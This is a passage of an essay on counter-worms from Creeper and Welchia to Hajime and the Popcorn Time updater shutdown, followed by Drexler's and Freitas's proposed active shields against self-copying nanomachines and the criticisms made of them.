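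Creeper is usually made to sound more alarming than it was. In History of Information's *The Creeper Worm, the First Computer Virus*, for example, Creeper "infected" computers and Reaper followed to delete it. Tomlinson thought "infected" was inaccurate and called Creeper "more like an allergy test than a common cold". No more than 28 ARPANET sites ran TENEX, and BBN needed their operators' permission to install the software that let programs move between machines. The team ran Creeper only a few times, mostly on its own machines, and Tomlinson said it never caused unintended problems. In *50 years of malware?*, Kopriva (2021) attributes the legend to people repeating it without checking the original sources. He concludes that Creeper was probably the first computer worm but was not malicious in any sense.

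Thomas's Creeper existed in only one place at a time, but Tomlinson made a version that sometimes copied itself. He imagined a program that would discover more data elsewhere and send a copy to analyse it while the original carried on. The copies would normally stop when they had finished, but a bug might prevent them from detecting that they had already visited a place, and then they would copy themselves forever. Tomlinson said that this possibility led to Reaper, but when the interviewer asked about his motive, he answered that it was "purely to get the satisfaction of having done it". Both answers may be true, since the danger was hypothetical and he had created it himself.

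Reaper moved between computers in the same authorised way as Creeper, so neither program had to break in. Tomlinson saw one difficulty, how to tell when Reaper had finished. There were so few computers that Reaper could keep a list and visit them all, unless part of the network became disconnected. A copy of Creeper could presumably also have moved to a computer that Reaper had just left, and Reaper would then have needed more than one tour.

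The interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear today's viruses from networks. Tomlinson replied that he had thought about it for "about 45 seconds" and did not think it was practical. He gave no reasons, but his account suggests that the original Reaper had an easier task, since he had a short list of computers, permission to enter them and a target whose code he knew. He no longer had the code of either program in 2014, so much of this history depends on his memory of events four decades earlier.

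### Cohen's proof about virus detection

Reaper only had to recognise Creeper. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no single program could recognise every virus. He defined a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs, whether or not it does any harm.

The proof assumes that there is a perfect detector, D, which correctly determines whether any program is a virus. An opponent can then write a program, P, that runs D on P's own code. If D classifies P as a virus, P stops without copying itself, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as not a virus, P copies itself, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

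This result rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake about any program. A detector can still recognise every virus on a list. It can even catch all viruses if people accept some false alarms; at the extreme, a detector that blocked every program would catch every virus. A computer's designer can also stop programs from altering one another, which limits viruses without identifying them. Ordinary antivirus software uses lists, among other methods, and a counter-worm needs to recognise only its particular target. But a new virus or worm can spread until somebody identifies it, and a worm can spread a long way in a few hours.

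### From Code Red to Welchia

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and claffy estimate in *Code-Red* that the epidemic, including later strains, cost more than 2.6 billion dollars. Many machines were still infected on 1 September, when someone using the name Herbert HexXer posted the code of a counter-worm, Code Green, to a security mailing list. He told readers to understand it before they played with it and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. Another post contained CRclean, a similar program that its author, Markus Kern, had deliberately broken. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching*, both programs were meant to force a repair on people who had not fixed their systems. Kern's precaution was better, because a disclaimer does nothing for someone whose computer the program damages.

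Two years later somebody released a counter-worm. The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a weakness in Microsoft Windows, for which Microsoft had already published a patch (a repair to the software). Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed about a week later. It used the same weakness, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Microsoft said the patch did not always install.

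The US Navy had escaped the Blaster worm because its antivirus software recognised it. The Navy was also about to install Microsoft's patch, which it had been testing because earlier patches had caused problems. The counter-worm Welchia arrived before the Navy installed the patch, and the antivirus software did not recognise it. By the time an antivirus update was ready, Welchia had infected thousands of the Navy's computers, and its traffic had nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy spokesman, Captain Chris Christopher, said he wished the Navy had sent out the patch two days earlier.

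Others had similar trouble. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Air Canada passengers in Vancouver queued to check in by hand, and that in Kentucky the worm interfered with the computers that handle vehicle registration, Medicaid and food stamps. Rowe (2003), an information technology manager at Oakland University, told a mailing list that a flood of messages from Welchia had effectively stopped all traffic on the university's network, which was also affected by a power cut. Pearson (2003) posted a graph showing a sharp rise in the same kind of message on Abilene, an American research network. He attributed some of the rise to Welchia but could not rule out other causes.

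The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Weaver (2003) cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy's network had become unusable. Route Fifty's figures suggest a smaller but still serious disruption, affecting about half of the network's roughly 97,000 users at the time.

Weaver and Dan Ellis, another worm researcher, trace the congestion to a fault in how Welchia searched for computers (*White worms don't work*, 2006). It flooded local networks with test messages, whereas Blaster had searched slowly and sent ordinary traffic. They also doubt that Welchia was meant as a rescue, because it left a hidden entrance on the computers it cleaned. In their view, it installed the patch to avoid infecting the same computer twice, and deleted Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable. Attackers commonly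 close the weakness they used, to keep others from taking over the computer, so the owner of a cleaned computer would have found it hard to tell whether Welchia was meant to help.

### Why a late counter-worm loses

A better programmer could have given Welchia a gentler search, but a counter-worm also has a problem of timing. Suppose that a worm and a counter-worm are spreading through the same group of vulnerable computers. S is the share still open to infection, I is the infected share and C is the cured share, so S + I + C = 1. Each copy of either program reaches b computers an hour, chosen at random from the group. Then:

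dI/dt = bI(S − C)

dC/dt = bC(1 − C)

The worm gains computers at the rate bIS, the number of infected computers multiplied by their chance of reaching an open one. This is the standard epidemic model, which *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* applies to worms. The counter-worm takes infected computers back at the rate bIC. It can also take open ones, so its targets are all the computers not yet cured, which gives the second equation. The contest is what *Encounter-based worms* (2007) calls one-sided, because the counter-worm can replace the worm but cannot be replaced by it. These assumptions are generous to the defender.

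Take 100,000 computers and let b be 1 per hour. The worm has infected 1,000 of them when somebody releases a single copy of the counter-worm. A program that spreads without interference from a starting share x needs ln((1 − x)/x)/b hours to reach half the group:

- For the worm alone, x is 0.01 and the time is ln 99, or about 4.6 hours.
- For the counter-worm, x is 0.00001 and the time is ln 99,999, or about 11.5 hours.

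When both run together, I/(SC) stays constant, which makes it possible to calculate how they spread over time. The infection peaks at 94,000 computers after about eight hours. After about 16 hours the counter-worm has cured 99 per cent of the group, but it reaches fewer than 700 computers before the worm does. Whether this is useful depends on what the worm is for. If the worm steals passwords as soon as it arrives, the cure comes too late for almost everybody, but if it waits several days for orders to attack a website, the counter-worm could still prevent the attack.

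A counter-worm may be unable to enter an infected computer, because the malicious worm may have closed the weakness it used to get in. Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between two equally fast worms among 300,000 vulnerable computers. They released the counter-worm when the malicious worm had infected 0.01 per cent, or 30 computers, which would require remarkably quick detection. In the median of 100 runs, the counter-worm saved less than 3 per cent of the computers. If the first program to arrive keeps the computer, one would expect about that result, roughly one computer in 31, because the malicious worm had 30 computers when the counter-worm started with one. Releasing the counter-worm after the malicious worm had reached 0.1 per cent or more made almost no difference. Even if both were released at the same moment, the counter-worm would be expected to save only half.

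In the example with 100,000 computers, the worm's head start is about 6.9 hours, the time it takes to spread from one computer to 1,000. Defenders could make up for this by releasing the counter-worm from 1,000 uninfected computers at once. The infection would then peak at about 17 per cent, and about 69,000 computers would never catch it. Alternatively, defenders could release a single copy that spread two and a half times as fast as the worm. But a faster search produces more traffic, and Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers can copy any trick that makes a counter-worm faster.

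Releasing the counter-worm earlier also has a drawback. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of gave slightly more than one false alarm a day, and an automatic system would release a counter-worm each time. The equations also leave out the network traffic that the counter-worm creates. By the end, almost 100,000 computers are running it and searching for others that no longer need it. Tomlinson's question about when Reaper's job was finished is much harder to answer for a counter-worm, because there is no list of 28 computers to check.

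In *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, Provos (2004) proposed setting up decoy computers that would wait for infected machines to contact them and then cure those machines. This would avoid the search and add much less traffic, because the decoys would deal only with machines that had already tried to attack something. But they would still alter other people's computers without asking, and they would not protect a machine before the worm reached it.

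A patch installed in advance helps far more than a counter-worm. If owners have patched 90,000 of the 100,000 computers before the outbreak, nine out of ten of the worm's attempts fail from the start. The worm then takes about 70 hours instead of seven to spread from one computer to 1,000, and it can never infect more than 10,000. This is why Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which administrators install a small program on every computer they look after and send repairs through it. This system doesn't have to search for its computers and cannot spread to anyone else's.

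A patch closes only the weakness it was written for. This limit may matter more in future, since researchers have demonstrated a cheap worm that uses AI to make decisions human hackers normally make (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*).

### Hajime and the devices nobody maintains

Patch management also depends on someone looking after the machine. The Mirai worm appeared in 2016 and spread through devices that many owners hardly think of as computers, such as routers and surveillance cameras. It infected over 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). Its operators could command them all together as a botnet, a network of captured machines.

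In October 2016, security researchers discovered another worm, Hajime, which took over the same kinds of device as Mirai and for a time spread faster than its malicious rivals. According to a news story reproduced in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a paper about a language model, Hajime's only visible action was a message to owners that included the words "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who tries to secure systems rather than exploit them.

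Switching an infected device off generally removes either worm but leaves the device as vulnerable as before, so in the equations it returns to S. Hajime therefore had to keep searching for as long as Mirai did. According to the news story, Hajime's author could also turn the captured devices into a massive attack network. The author's message was sincere as far as anyone could tell, but a promise from a stranger who has already broken into a camera gives its owner little protection.

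BrickerBot, which researchers found in 2017, kept Mirai from infecting insecure devices by damaging them until they stopped working. Like the war on machines that Butler had called for, it protected people by destroying machines, in this case at the owners' expense. A destroyed device could not be infected again or used in a botnet's attacks. However, destroying it could also cut off a household's telephone or disable an alarm, and the program had no way to detect this.

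Cao, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, tried to keep the benefits of a counter-worm while getting the owner's agreement. In their design, the manufacturer runs a "white" version of Mirai. At an agreed time, the owner restarts the infected device, which clears the infection, and the white version enters before any other program can. It then keeps other versions of Mirai out and sends regular signals to the manufacturer, which reinstalls it if the signals stop. Cao and colleagues built a full prototype and reported that it kept Mirai out effectively.

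The design addresses consent and, through regular signals, the problem of restarts. But the owner has to know about the infection and answer the manufacturer's message, and an owner who would do that might also install an update if one were offered. The design would be most useful for devices that are hard to update and whose manufacturers are still in business, and it would not help with a camera whose owner has forgotten about it.

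### Consent, damage and liability

The best argument for counter-worms is that they can reach forgotten machines that no administrator looks after, which patch management can't. An owner who leaves a camera infected also puts other people at risk, so it seems wrong to give that owner a complete veto over removing the infection, and often the owner can't be found.

Weaver and Ellis note that entering a computer without permission is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and a felony in the United States. Even a worm authorised by one government can spread to another country, where that country's laws apply. If it does enough damage there, that country might treat it as an act of war.

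This strictness has a reason besides respect for property. Suppose that a counter-worm saves each of 100,000 owners an average of 20 dollars, but ruins one computer in a thousand, at a cost of 5,000 dollars per computer. The total benefit is 2 million dollars and the damage only 500,000, so on these invented figures it looks worthwhile. But the damage falls on 100 people who never agreed to the risk and cannot claim compensation if the author is anonymous. An author who will not have to pay also has less reason to test the program properly. If a known organisation had to compensate those 100 owners, it could do so and still leave everyone better off, but it would want to be much surer of the figures first.

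Permission is easiest to get when one organisation owns all the computers. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests that automatic counter-attacks might be immediately useful inside a company or government network, even though legal and ethical questions may have discouraged people from considering them for the internet. Weaver and Ellis would object that such an owner can install patch management, which is faster and safer. They concede that patch management cannot reliably recover a computer that an attacker has already taken over, because malicious programs often disable the defences.

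Recent operations have used central control instead of a program that spreads. In October 2026 the Dutch security firm Eye Security described how it had disabled an abandoned updater on other people's computers. The updater, left behind by Time4Popcorn, an app for watching pirated films, would install anything it received from certain web addresses that nobody owned any more. Eye Security registered one of the addresses and estimated that 2.5 to 3 million Windows computers and at least 250,000 Macs were still connecting. An attacker could have done the same and taken control of the computers. After taking legal advice, the firm sent an update that switched the updater off and, by its account, deleted no files and collected no data. It sent more than 2 million of these updates between November 2025 and March 2026 and cut the traffic by 98 per cent, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers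 Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026).

This method avoided most of Welchia's faults. The computers contacted the firm, so it did not have to search for them. It could watch the results and stop at any time, and it did so when too few computers were left to interest a criminal. It also ran the operation under its own name, so anyone with a damaged computer would know whom to blame. The users still had not given permission. Eye Security argued that although the users had installed the app, none had chosen to keep a forgotten updater running for years.

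Antivirus programs began to flag the update as malicious, which The Hacker News considers a fair description of a program that disables part of Windows. Eye Security changed the update until only one antivirus program still flagged it. The firm had a good reason, since every product that blocked the update left the dangerous updater running, but a criminal would have made the same kind of changes. Whether the update was a repair or an attack depended on what the owner would have wanted, which a detector cannot determine from the code.

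Police have carried out similar operations with legal authority. In 2021 Dutch police sent an update to disable the Emotet botnet's software on its victims' computers. On 12 November 2026 the US government announced that, with a court's authorisation, it had removed the malicious software Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including websites that criminals had taken over. It also seized internet addresses that the criminals used to deliver and control the software. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The choice of targets resembles Saltarello's in *L'uomo meccanico*, who went to the control room and left the steel man alone. A court's approval means that someone outside the operation has examined the plan beforehand, though it is not the same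 as the owners' consent.

The United States has generally barred private companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 now directs the government to authorise vetted companies to carry out surveillance and disruptive operations, under federal oversight, against suspected foreign criminal groups, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments will direct the programme, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the effort succeeds. A counter-worm would be poorly suited to such a programme, because most of the computers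 it entered would belong to the criminals' victims.

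## Automatic defences against self-copying machines

Between 1986 and 2006, a few engineers worked on how to stop a machine that copies itself, is smaller than a bacterium and feeds on whatever it finds outdoors. This was a larger version of the problem that counter-worms had failed to solve. Nobody has built either the threat or the defence, so the debate consists entirely of engineering proposals and criticisms of them.

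The American engineer K. Eric Drexler started the debate with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology, the building of things from individual atoms and molecules. Drexler predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. He hoped they would cure diseases and make people rich, but he also thought that some replicators, or self-copying machines, could outcompete living things. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and cover the land in inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that ate everything could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in the field called this the "gray goo" problem, although Drexler pointed out that the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

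### Twenty hours of doubling

If a replicator doubled its numbers every hour and nobody noticed for 20 hours, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, copies. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest possible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. A million of these would be easy to miss, because together they would weigh about two billionths of a gram. They would not weigh a kilogram until 59 hours had passed. After 109 hours, or four and a half days, they would have used up the carbon in every living thing, if they always had food within reach and never overheated.

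Like a counter-worm, a defence that copies itself at the same speed cannot make up for a late start: if it begins 20 hours late, it stays a million times smaller. Defenders that destroy replicators do better. Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, gave a condition for holding a population of replicators steady, which for machines of equal size is:

G ≥ B × (d/r)

Here G is the number of defenders, B the number of replicators, d the time a defender takes to find and destroy one replicator, and r the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If d is a minute and r is an hour, about 17,500 defenders can stop a million replicators from increasing. If the defence starts an hour later, it needs 35,000 defenders, and after another 19 hours it needs 18 billion. The defenders therefore have to be in place beforehand, and near the outbreak. A minute is also optimistic early on, when a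 defender might have to search a whole forest for a few replicators.

### Drexler's plan to buy time

Drexler expected dangerous replicators to become possible before defences against them did. He thought the replicators would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The defences would also have to be built with assemblers, which would already have made the threat possible.

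Drexler therefore proposed ways for whoever first developed assemblers, which he called the "leading force", to delay the danger. It could keep replicators behind several walls or in space, and build in counters that stopped them after a fixed number of copies. It could give the public "limited assemblers" that made only approved products, so fewer people would have reason to develop their own. It could also destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers. He did not expect any of this to work forever. Stopping independent development indefinitely would take worldwide policing on a totalitarian scale, which he considered about as dangerous as the replicators.

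Drexler proposed the active shield as a permanent defence. Its nanomachines would work somewhat like white blood cells, automatically finding and destroying dangerous replicators. A wall would only keep replicators out, and Drexler thought an organised enemy could get through any wall.

Drexler left open how a shield would recognise its targets, and admitted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. His clearest example is a shield against nuclear missiles. Its sensors detect a thousand launches, its computer classifies them as an attempted first strike, and it tries to destroy the missiles. It fires only at mass launches and cannot distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. The equivalent rule for replicators might be to attack anything that multiplies too fast, but bacteria also multiply fast. Fourteen years later, Freitas still listed ways of telling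 friend from foe among the subjects needing research.

### Sealed laboratories and a million years of engineering

Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a computer accessory about the size of a thumb, to let people design shields safely. Its work space would be no wider than a human hair but have room for millions of assemblers. The work space would sit inside a layer of sensors, a small shell, a charge of metal and oxidiser, insulation, a thick diamond shell and more sensors. If anything pierced either layer of sensors, the charge would burn the contents at nearly the temperature of the Sun's surface, and the diamond shell would contain the blast.

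Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automatic design programs would use these laboratories to set replicators and shields against each other in a long series of tiny battles. Drexler's model was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. Promising shields would then go to Earthlike test environments in space.

Designs for dangerous replicators could leave the sealed laboratory even if the replicators themselves could not. The contests would produce designs for the best attackers anyone could devise, along with the best shields. Someone with an unrestricted assembler could then build one of those attackers without opening a sealed laboratory. Drexler wanted the public to review designs before anyone used them outside, but this would not stop someone who chose to ignore the review.

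He had several reasons for thinking that defenders would win anyway. Living things have defended themselves against bacteria and viruses for a billion years, using molecular machines against molecular machines. An established defender has prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. AI would add to these advantages. If automatic design systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a leading force that used them for one year could put the equivalent of a million years of engineering into its shields.

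The comparison with immune systems offers limited reassurance because, as Drexler acknowledged, immune systems often fail. A species can survive those failures because some of its many members recover or never catch the disease. There is only one biosphere, so a shield for the whole planet would have to be more reliable than any immune system has been.

Drexler also expected the leading force to use its temporary military superiority to keep opponents from catching up. A shield would then face only what people could collect in secret, much as a police force does. This would make the engineering easier, but it would also make the shield's owner a guardian over everyone else. In the next chapter, Drexler advises the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, which they would find hard to do while keeping opponents from catching up.

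### Did Drexler mean shields to stop dangerous AI?

Drexler's chapter on these dangers introduces replicators and "thinking machines" together. He warned that AI systems might out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. He also feared that a state with both technologies would no longer need workers, and that a totalitarian one might then kill them.

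Drexler's account of shields has little about stopping an AI. In one sentence he argues that since institutions can control other institutions, AI systems can probably control AI systems. He mostly hoped to make AI trustworthy through ordinary methods of reliable engineering. Several teams could independently write programs for the same task, and the programs could vote on the answer so that one team's mistake would not decide the result. An AI could have parts that rejected unethical actions, much as a conscience does. People would also use intelligent machines "to check and balance one another", an idea he returned to in his later work on AI.

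Chapter 12 presents shields as "permanent protection against the new dangers", which include AI, but Drexler described a mechanism only for replicators and missiles. His plan also used AI to design the shields, and people who could not trust the AI would have no good reason to trust a shield it had designed.

### Could anyone design a shield?

Dan Offutt of Philips Laboratories in New York State argued that no AI, however fast, would ever design a working shield. He posted the argument, *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity* (Offutt, 1989), to an internet discussion group about nanotechnology. His example was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The problem can be stated in a few pages of code, but he thought that finding the best route through a million random cities would take 10<sup>100,000</sup> supercomputers more than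 a trillion years. He considered an artificial immune system much more complex than that.

The group's moderator, who signed himself JoSH, replied that only the optimal shield would be so hard to find. He argued that people write useful programs and play acceptable chess without finding the best possible program or move. He is right about the route-finding example: programs have found routes through more than a million cities that are within a fraction of one per cent of the shortest. But an attacker would look for the one case that an acceptable shield handles badly, and the defenders might not get another chance, as a losing chess player does.

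Offutt's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that designers would need to know how replicators behave inside a human body, and could find out only by infecting people, which nobody should allow. He pointed out that the immune system evolved through what were in effect experiments of this kind, over billions of years. Drexler's laboratories could hold biological samples, but these would provide only part of this knowledge, because a sample of cells can't show everything that happens in a whole person. Offutt preferred to work on fixed barriers and methods of sterilisation, which require less knowledge of the replicators, though sterilising a place also kills everything else living there.

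### How heat slows a runaway

Freitas asked how fast replicators could consume the living world, a process he called "ecophagy". If copying took 100 seconds and nothing slowed them, they could finish in a little over two hours. Spreading around the world would take longer. Wind would need about a month to carry them from a single place, but an attacker could reduce this to six hours by releasing them in 10,000 places. A shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower, at least for the designs that existed in 2000.

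Heat sets a more general limit. Using an estimate of Drexler's, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules, around two and a half times as much as burning a kilogram of fat. There are about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter, so converting it would release 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. The time needed to stay at or below a temperature T, in kelvins, is:

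t = E / (kT<sup>4</sup> − S)

E is the waste heat and kT<sup>4</sup> is the power the Earth radiates, with k equal to 2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup>. S is the power the Earth receives from sunlight, 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. In this simple model the Earth starts at about 281 K. If it warms by 4 °C, it radiates an extra 10<sup>16</sup> watts, and t is 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or roughly 20 months. Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought climate measurements would reveal that much warming immediately. Faster replicators would produce more heat, so they would be noticed sooner.

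He also considered replicators that could live on something other than living matter, at least at first.

| Case | What the replicators use | Freitas's estimate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ecophagy | Living matter | About 20 months to finish | 4 °C of warming |
| Faster ecophagy | Living matter | About 7 months for the last 17 doublings | About 19 °C of warming |
| "Gray plankton" | Methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | Detectable at about 20,000 tonnes | Warmer water near the seabed |
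| "Gray dust" | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | 2 days to block out the Sun | Dimmer sunlight |
| "Gray lichens" | Rock and sunlight | 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life | Machines in samples of soil and rock |

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect all of these early enough. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, while still allowing computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences. Later, people could sample land, sea and air directly for replicators. The moratorium and the satellites are the most practical parts of his plan, because neither requires nanotechnology.

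### Finney's objections to the numbers

The American programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised the calculations but thought the 20-month case made no sense, because replicators would slow down that much only if they had a chance of consuming the world unnoticed. He argued that people would not dismiss the loss of New York just because the global temperature had risen by no more than four degrees.

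If the replicators cannot avoid detection, staying cool gives them no advantage. By Freitas's formula, replicators working as fast as they could without boiling the water in their food would take about a month to finish, but their heat would kill nearly everyone long before then.

Finney also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had estimated it for designs that did not try to save energy, but replicators designed for stealth would try to. Freitas's own figure for plants was 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. With 10 megajoules instead of 100, the seven-month case takes about three weeks. Freitas had argued, plausibly, that early designs would waste energy, particularly if they had to digest many kinds of food. But that would protect people only until more efficient designs appeared.

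Defenders might also detect replicators too late to stop them. Freitas calculated that the airborne dust would go from blocking one per cent of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He proposed that a million sites each launch 88 kilograms of defensive robots, which would spread a net of extremely fine fibres over the whole planet and filter out the dust as they sank through the air. One sweep would take about 24 hours. More sensitive monitors might detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final amount, but that would give only about 14 hours' warning, so the sky would still go dark before the first sweep ended.

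Freitas answered that the dust runs on sunlight, so its growth would stop accelerating once it had blocked the Sun, and the nets could then catch up. He also thought other arrangements might filter the whole atmosphere in 15 minutes. But somebody would have to build and supply a million launch sites in advance, against a danger that might never appear.

### Inspecting every cell on Earth

Freitas's most ambitious defence was against replicators that multiply quietly and then all attack at once. He proposed 10<sup>21</sup> microscopic inspectors that would enter every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year and spend 100 seconds in each. Together they would take up about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, about a thousandth of the power people generated at the time.

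Even yearly inspections could be useful, because each new replicator gives the inspectors another chance to find one. If the replicators doubled hourly inside living cells, an inspector would typically find the first one after 12 or 13 hours, when there were about 6,000. In Freitas's example, a milligram of replicators in a large redwood contains about a hundred million machines, and an inspector would find one in about a tenth of a second.

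Freitas thought defenders would have other advantages. They could prepare overwhelming numbers in advance, they would not have to copy themselves or hide, and a complex machine is easier to destroy than to build. Finney noticed that this last point reverses the usual argument, which gives replicators the advantage because they only have to destroy while defenders have to preserve. Both arguments are partly right, because a defender can easily wreck a replicator but must do so without wrecking the cell around it. Freitas accepted that once the replicators stopped copying and started destroying, only preparation, of these advantages, would still fully help the defenders.

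Finney's main objection was that the shield would be harder to build than the replicators it was meant to stop. The inspectors would be among the most sophisticated machines imaginable, while the replicators in Freitas's heat calculations used energy less efficiently than grass. Finney wrote that by the time anyone could build such a shield, grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. Drexler had conceded much the same point in 1986, which is why he wanted to gain time first. Freitas's calculations are a good reason to watch for replicators, but they don't show that the shield could be ready in time.

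### A shield that attacks what it guards

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could threaten human survival. He also feared that an active shield would attack the living world, much as the body's defences attack the body in an autoimmune disease. Later that year, in a remark quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

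Random mistakes would probably not prove him right. Freitas's inspectors would examine about 10<sup>19</sup> cells a second. If they wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in a trillion, they would kill ten million cells every second. But these losses would be spread over the whole living world, so a person would lose only about 100 cells a year, which nobody would notice.

A mistaken rule would be much worse, because every inspector would apply it everywhere. If the description of a dangerous replicator also fit a common soil bacterium or a new kind of medical robot, the shield would attack all of them at the same time. In autoimmune diseases, the body similarly misidentifies the same healthy tissue as a threat again and again. Like Klaatu's robot policemen, the shield would act before anyone could check its decision, because Freitas wanted a response within a fraction of a second.

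Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves. This would limit the damage from a faulty shield, which would have only the machines people had already made, whereas a self-copying shield could become the runaway it was supposed to prevent. Designers could also make the response gentler, for instance by having inspectors capture a suspect and wait for confirmation. That would suit the nets better than the cells. Freitas noted that nets would also catch birds and insects (there are at least 10<sup>18</sup> insects), some with replicators in their airways, and that people would need procedures for inspecting and releasing them.

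Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle replied to Joy that blocking research would fail and would mainly delay defences built by responsible people, so attackers would meet no resistance. Freitas repeated the argument in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006). It is a reasonable case against a general ban, but it doesn't answer Joy's objection, because a shield can be necessary and still attack what it protects. By late 2003 Joy had moved closer to Freitas and Merkle's position, saying that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

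### The shield as a weapon

Drexler also knew that a shield's owner might use it to attack, since defences usually double as weapons. He wrote that a system able to destroy attacking missiles could generally also destroy an opponent's defences, or blockade space so that the opponent could not build any. He wanted active shields to "protect without threatening", so he proposed limiting what they could do. His missile shield would ignore small flights, treat both sides alike and take no daily orders from generals. Other countries could inspect its design and manufacture.

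These limits are sensible, but an attacker could get around the first one by sending missiles in small groups. They are also harder to apply to replicators, because a shield against replicators has to act on something microscopic and can't wait for a sign as large as a thousand launches. Inspections would show other governments what the machines did on the day of the visit, but the owner might change the instructions later. If nobody could change them, people would be in the same position as Sledge, who could not change his humanoids.

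In a mailing-list post of January 2001, John Marlow argued that to be of any use, Drexler's shields would have to be AI-controlled weapons superior to all others. This is a little too strong, since a shield needs to beat only the replicators it meets. But a system with access to every cell on Earth could kill anyone, whatever its owner first built it for. Drexler had warned in the same book that states could fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices and use nanomachines to sedate or alter whole populations. Freitas's inspectors would already be in place to do this, so in the terms used here they would be a guardian machine as well as a counter-machine.

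### Drexler revises the danger

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained to a general audience that a factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny fixed parts, would be simpler and more efficient than a free-living replicator, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway one. He called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still thought he had been right to describe the risks in 1986, but wished he had chosen a less catchy name.

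The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five abilities that a runaway replicator would need to combine in one tiny device. It would have to move about, protect itself with a shell, carry complete instructions, break down random chemicals and build copies from the results. A desktop factory needs few of these abilities, and its parts would stop working if removed, so an accident there could not produce grey goo.

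Somebody could still build a replicator deliberately. Drexler accepted that this was physically possible, and he and Phoenix wrote that governments could and should prohibit it. The Center compared the likely culprits to people who release computer viruses for amusement. But Drexler now thought the main danger was how people would choose to use powerful technology, particularly in competition between states. Weapons that do not copy themselves would be easier to build and would attract more money.

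This weakens the case for the shield as well as the fear of self-copying machines. Much of the monitoring Freitas proposed would detect such machines by the heat they produce as they multiply or by their accumulation. An enemy could make ordinary weapons in a factory and store them without causing an outbreak that this monitoring could detect. Drexler recommended treating that danger as a matter of military competition and arms control.

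### NanoShield and the state of the technology

Others continued to plan defences against replicators. In 2006 Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote a proposal called NanoShield for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival. The planned hardware was on a very large scale. In the foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), its spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, said the fund would not pay for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. Utility fog is a hypothetical swarm of tiny robots that link arms to form a solid object. The lasers would obviously have been weapons as well as defences.

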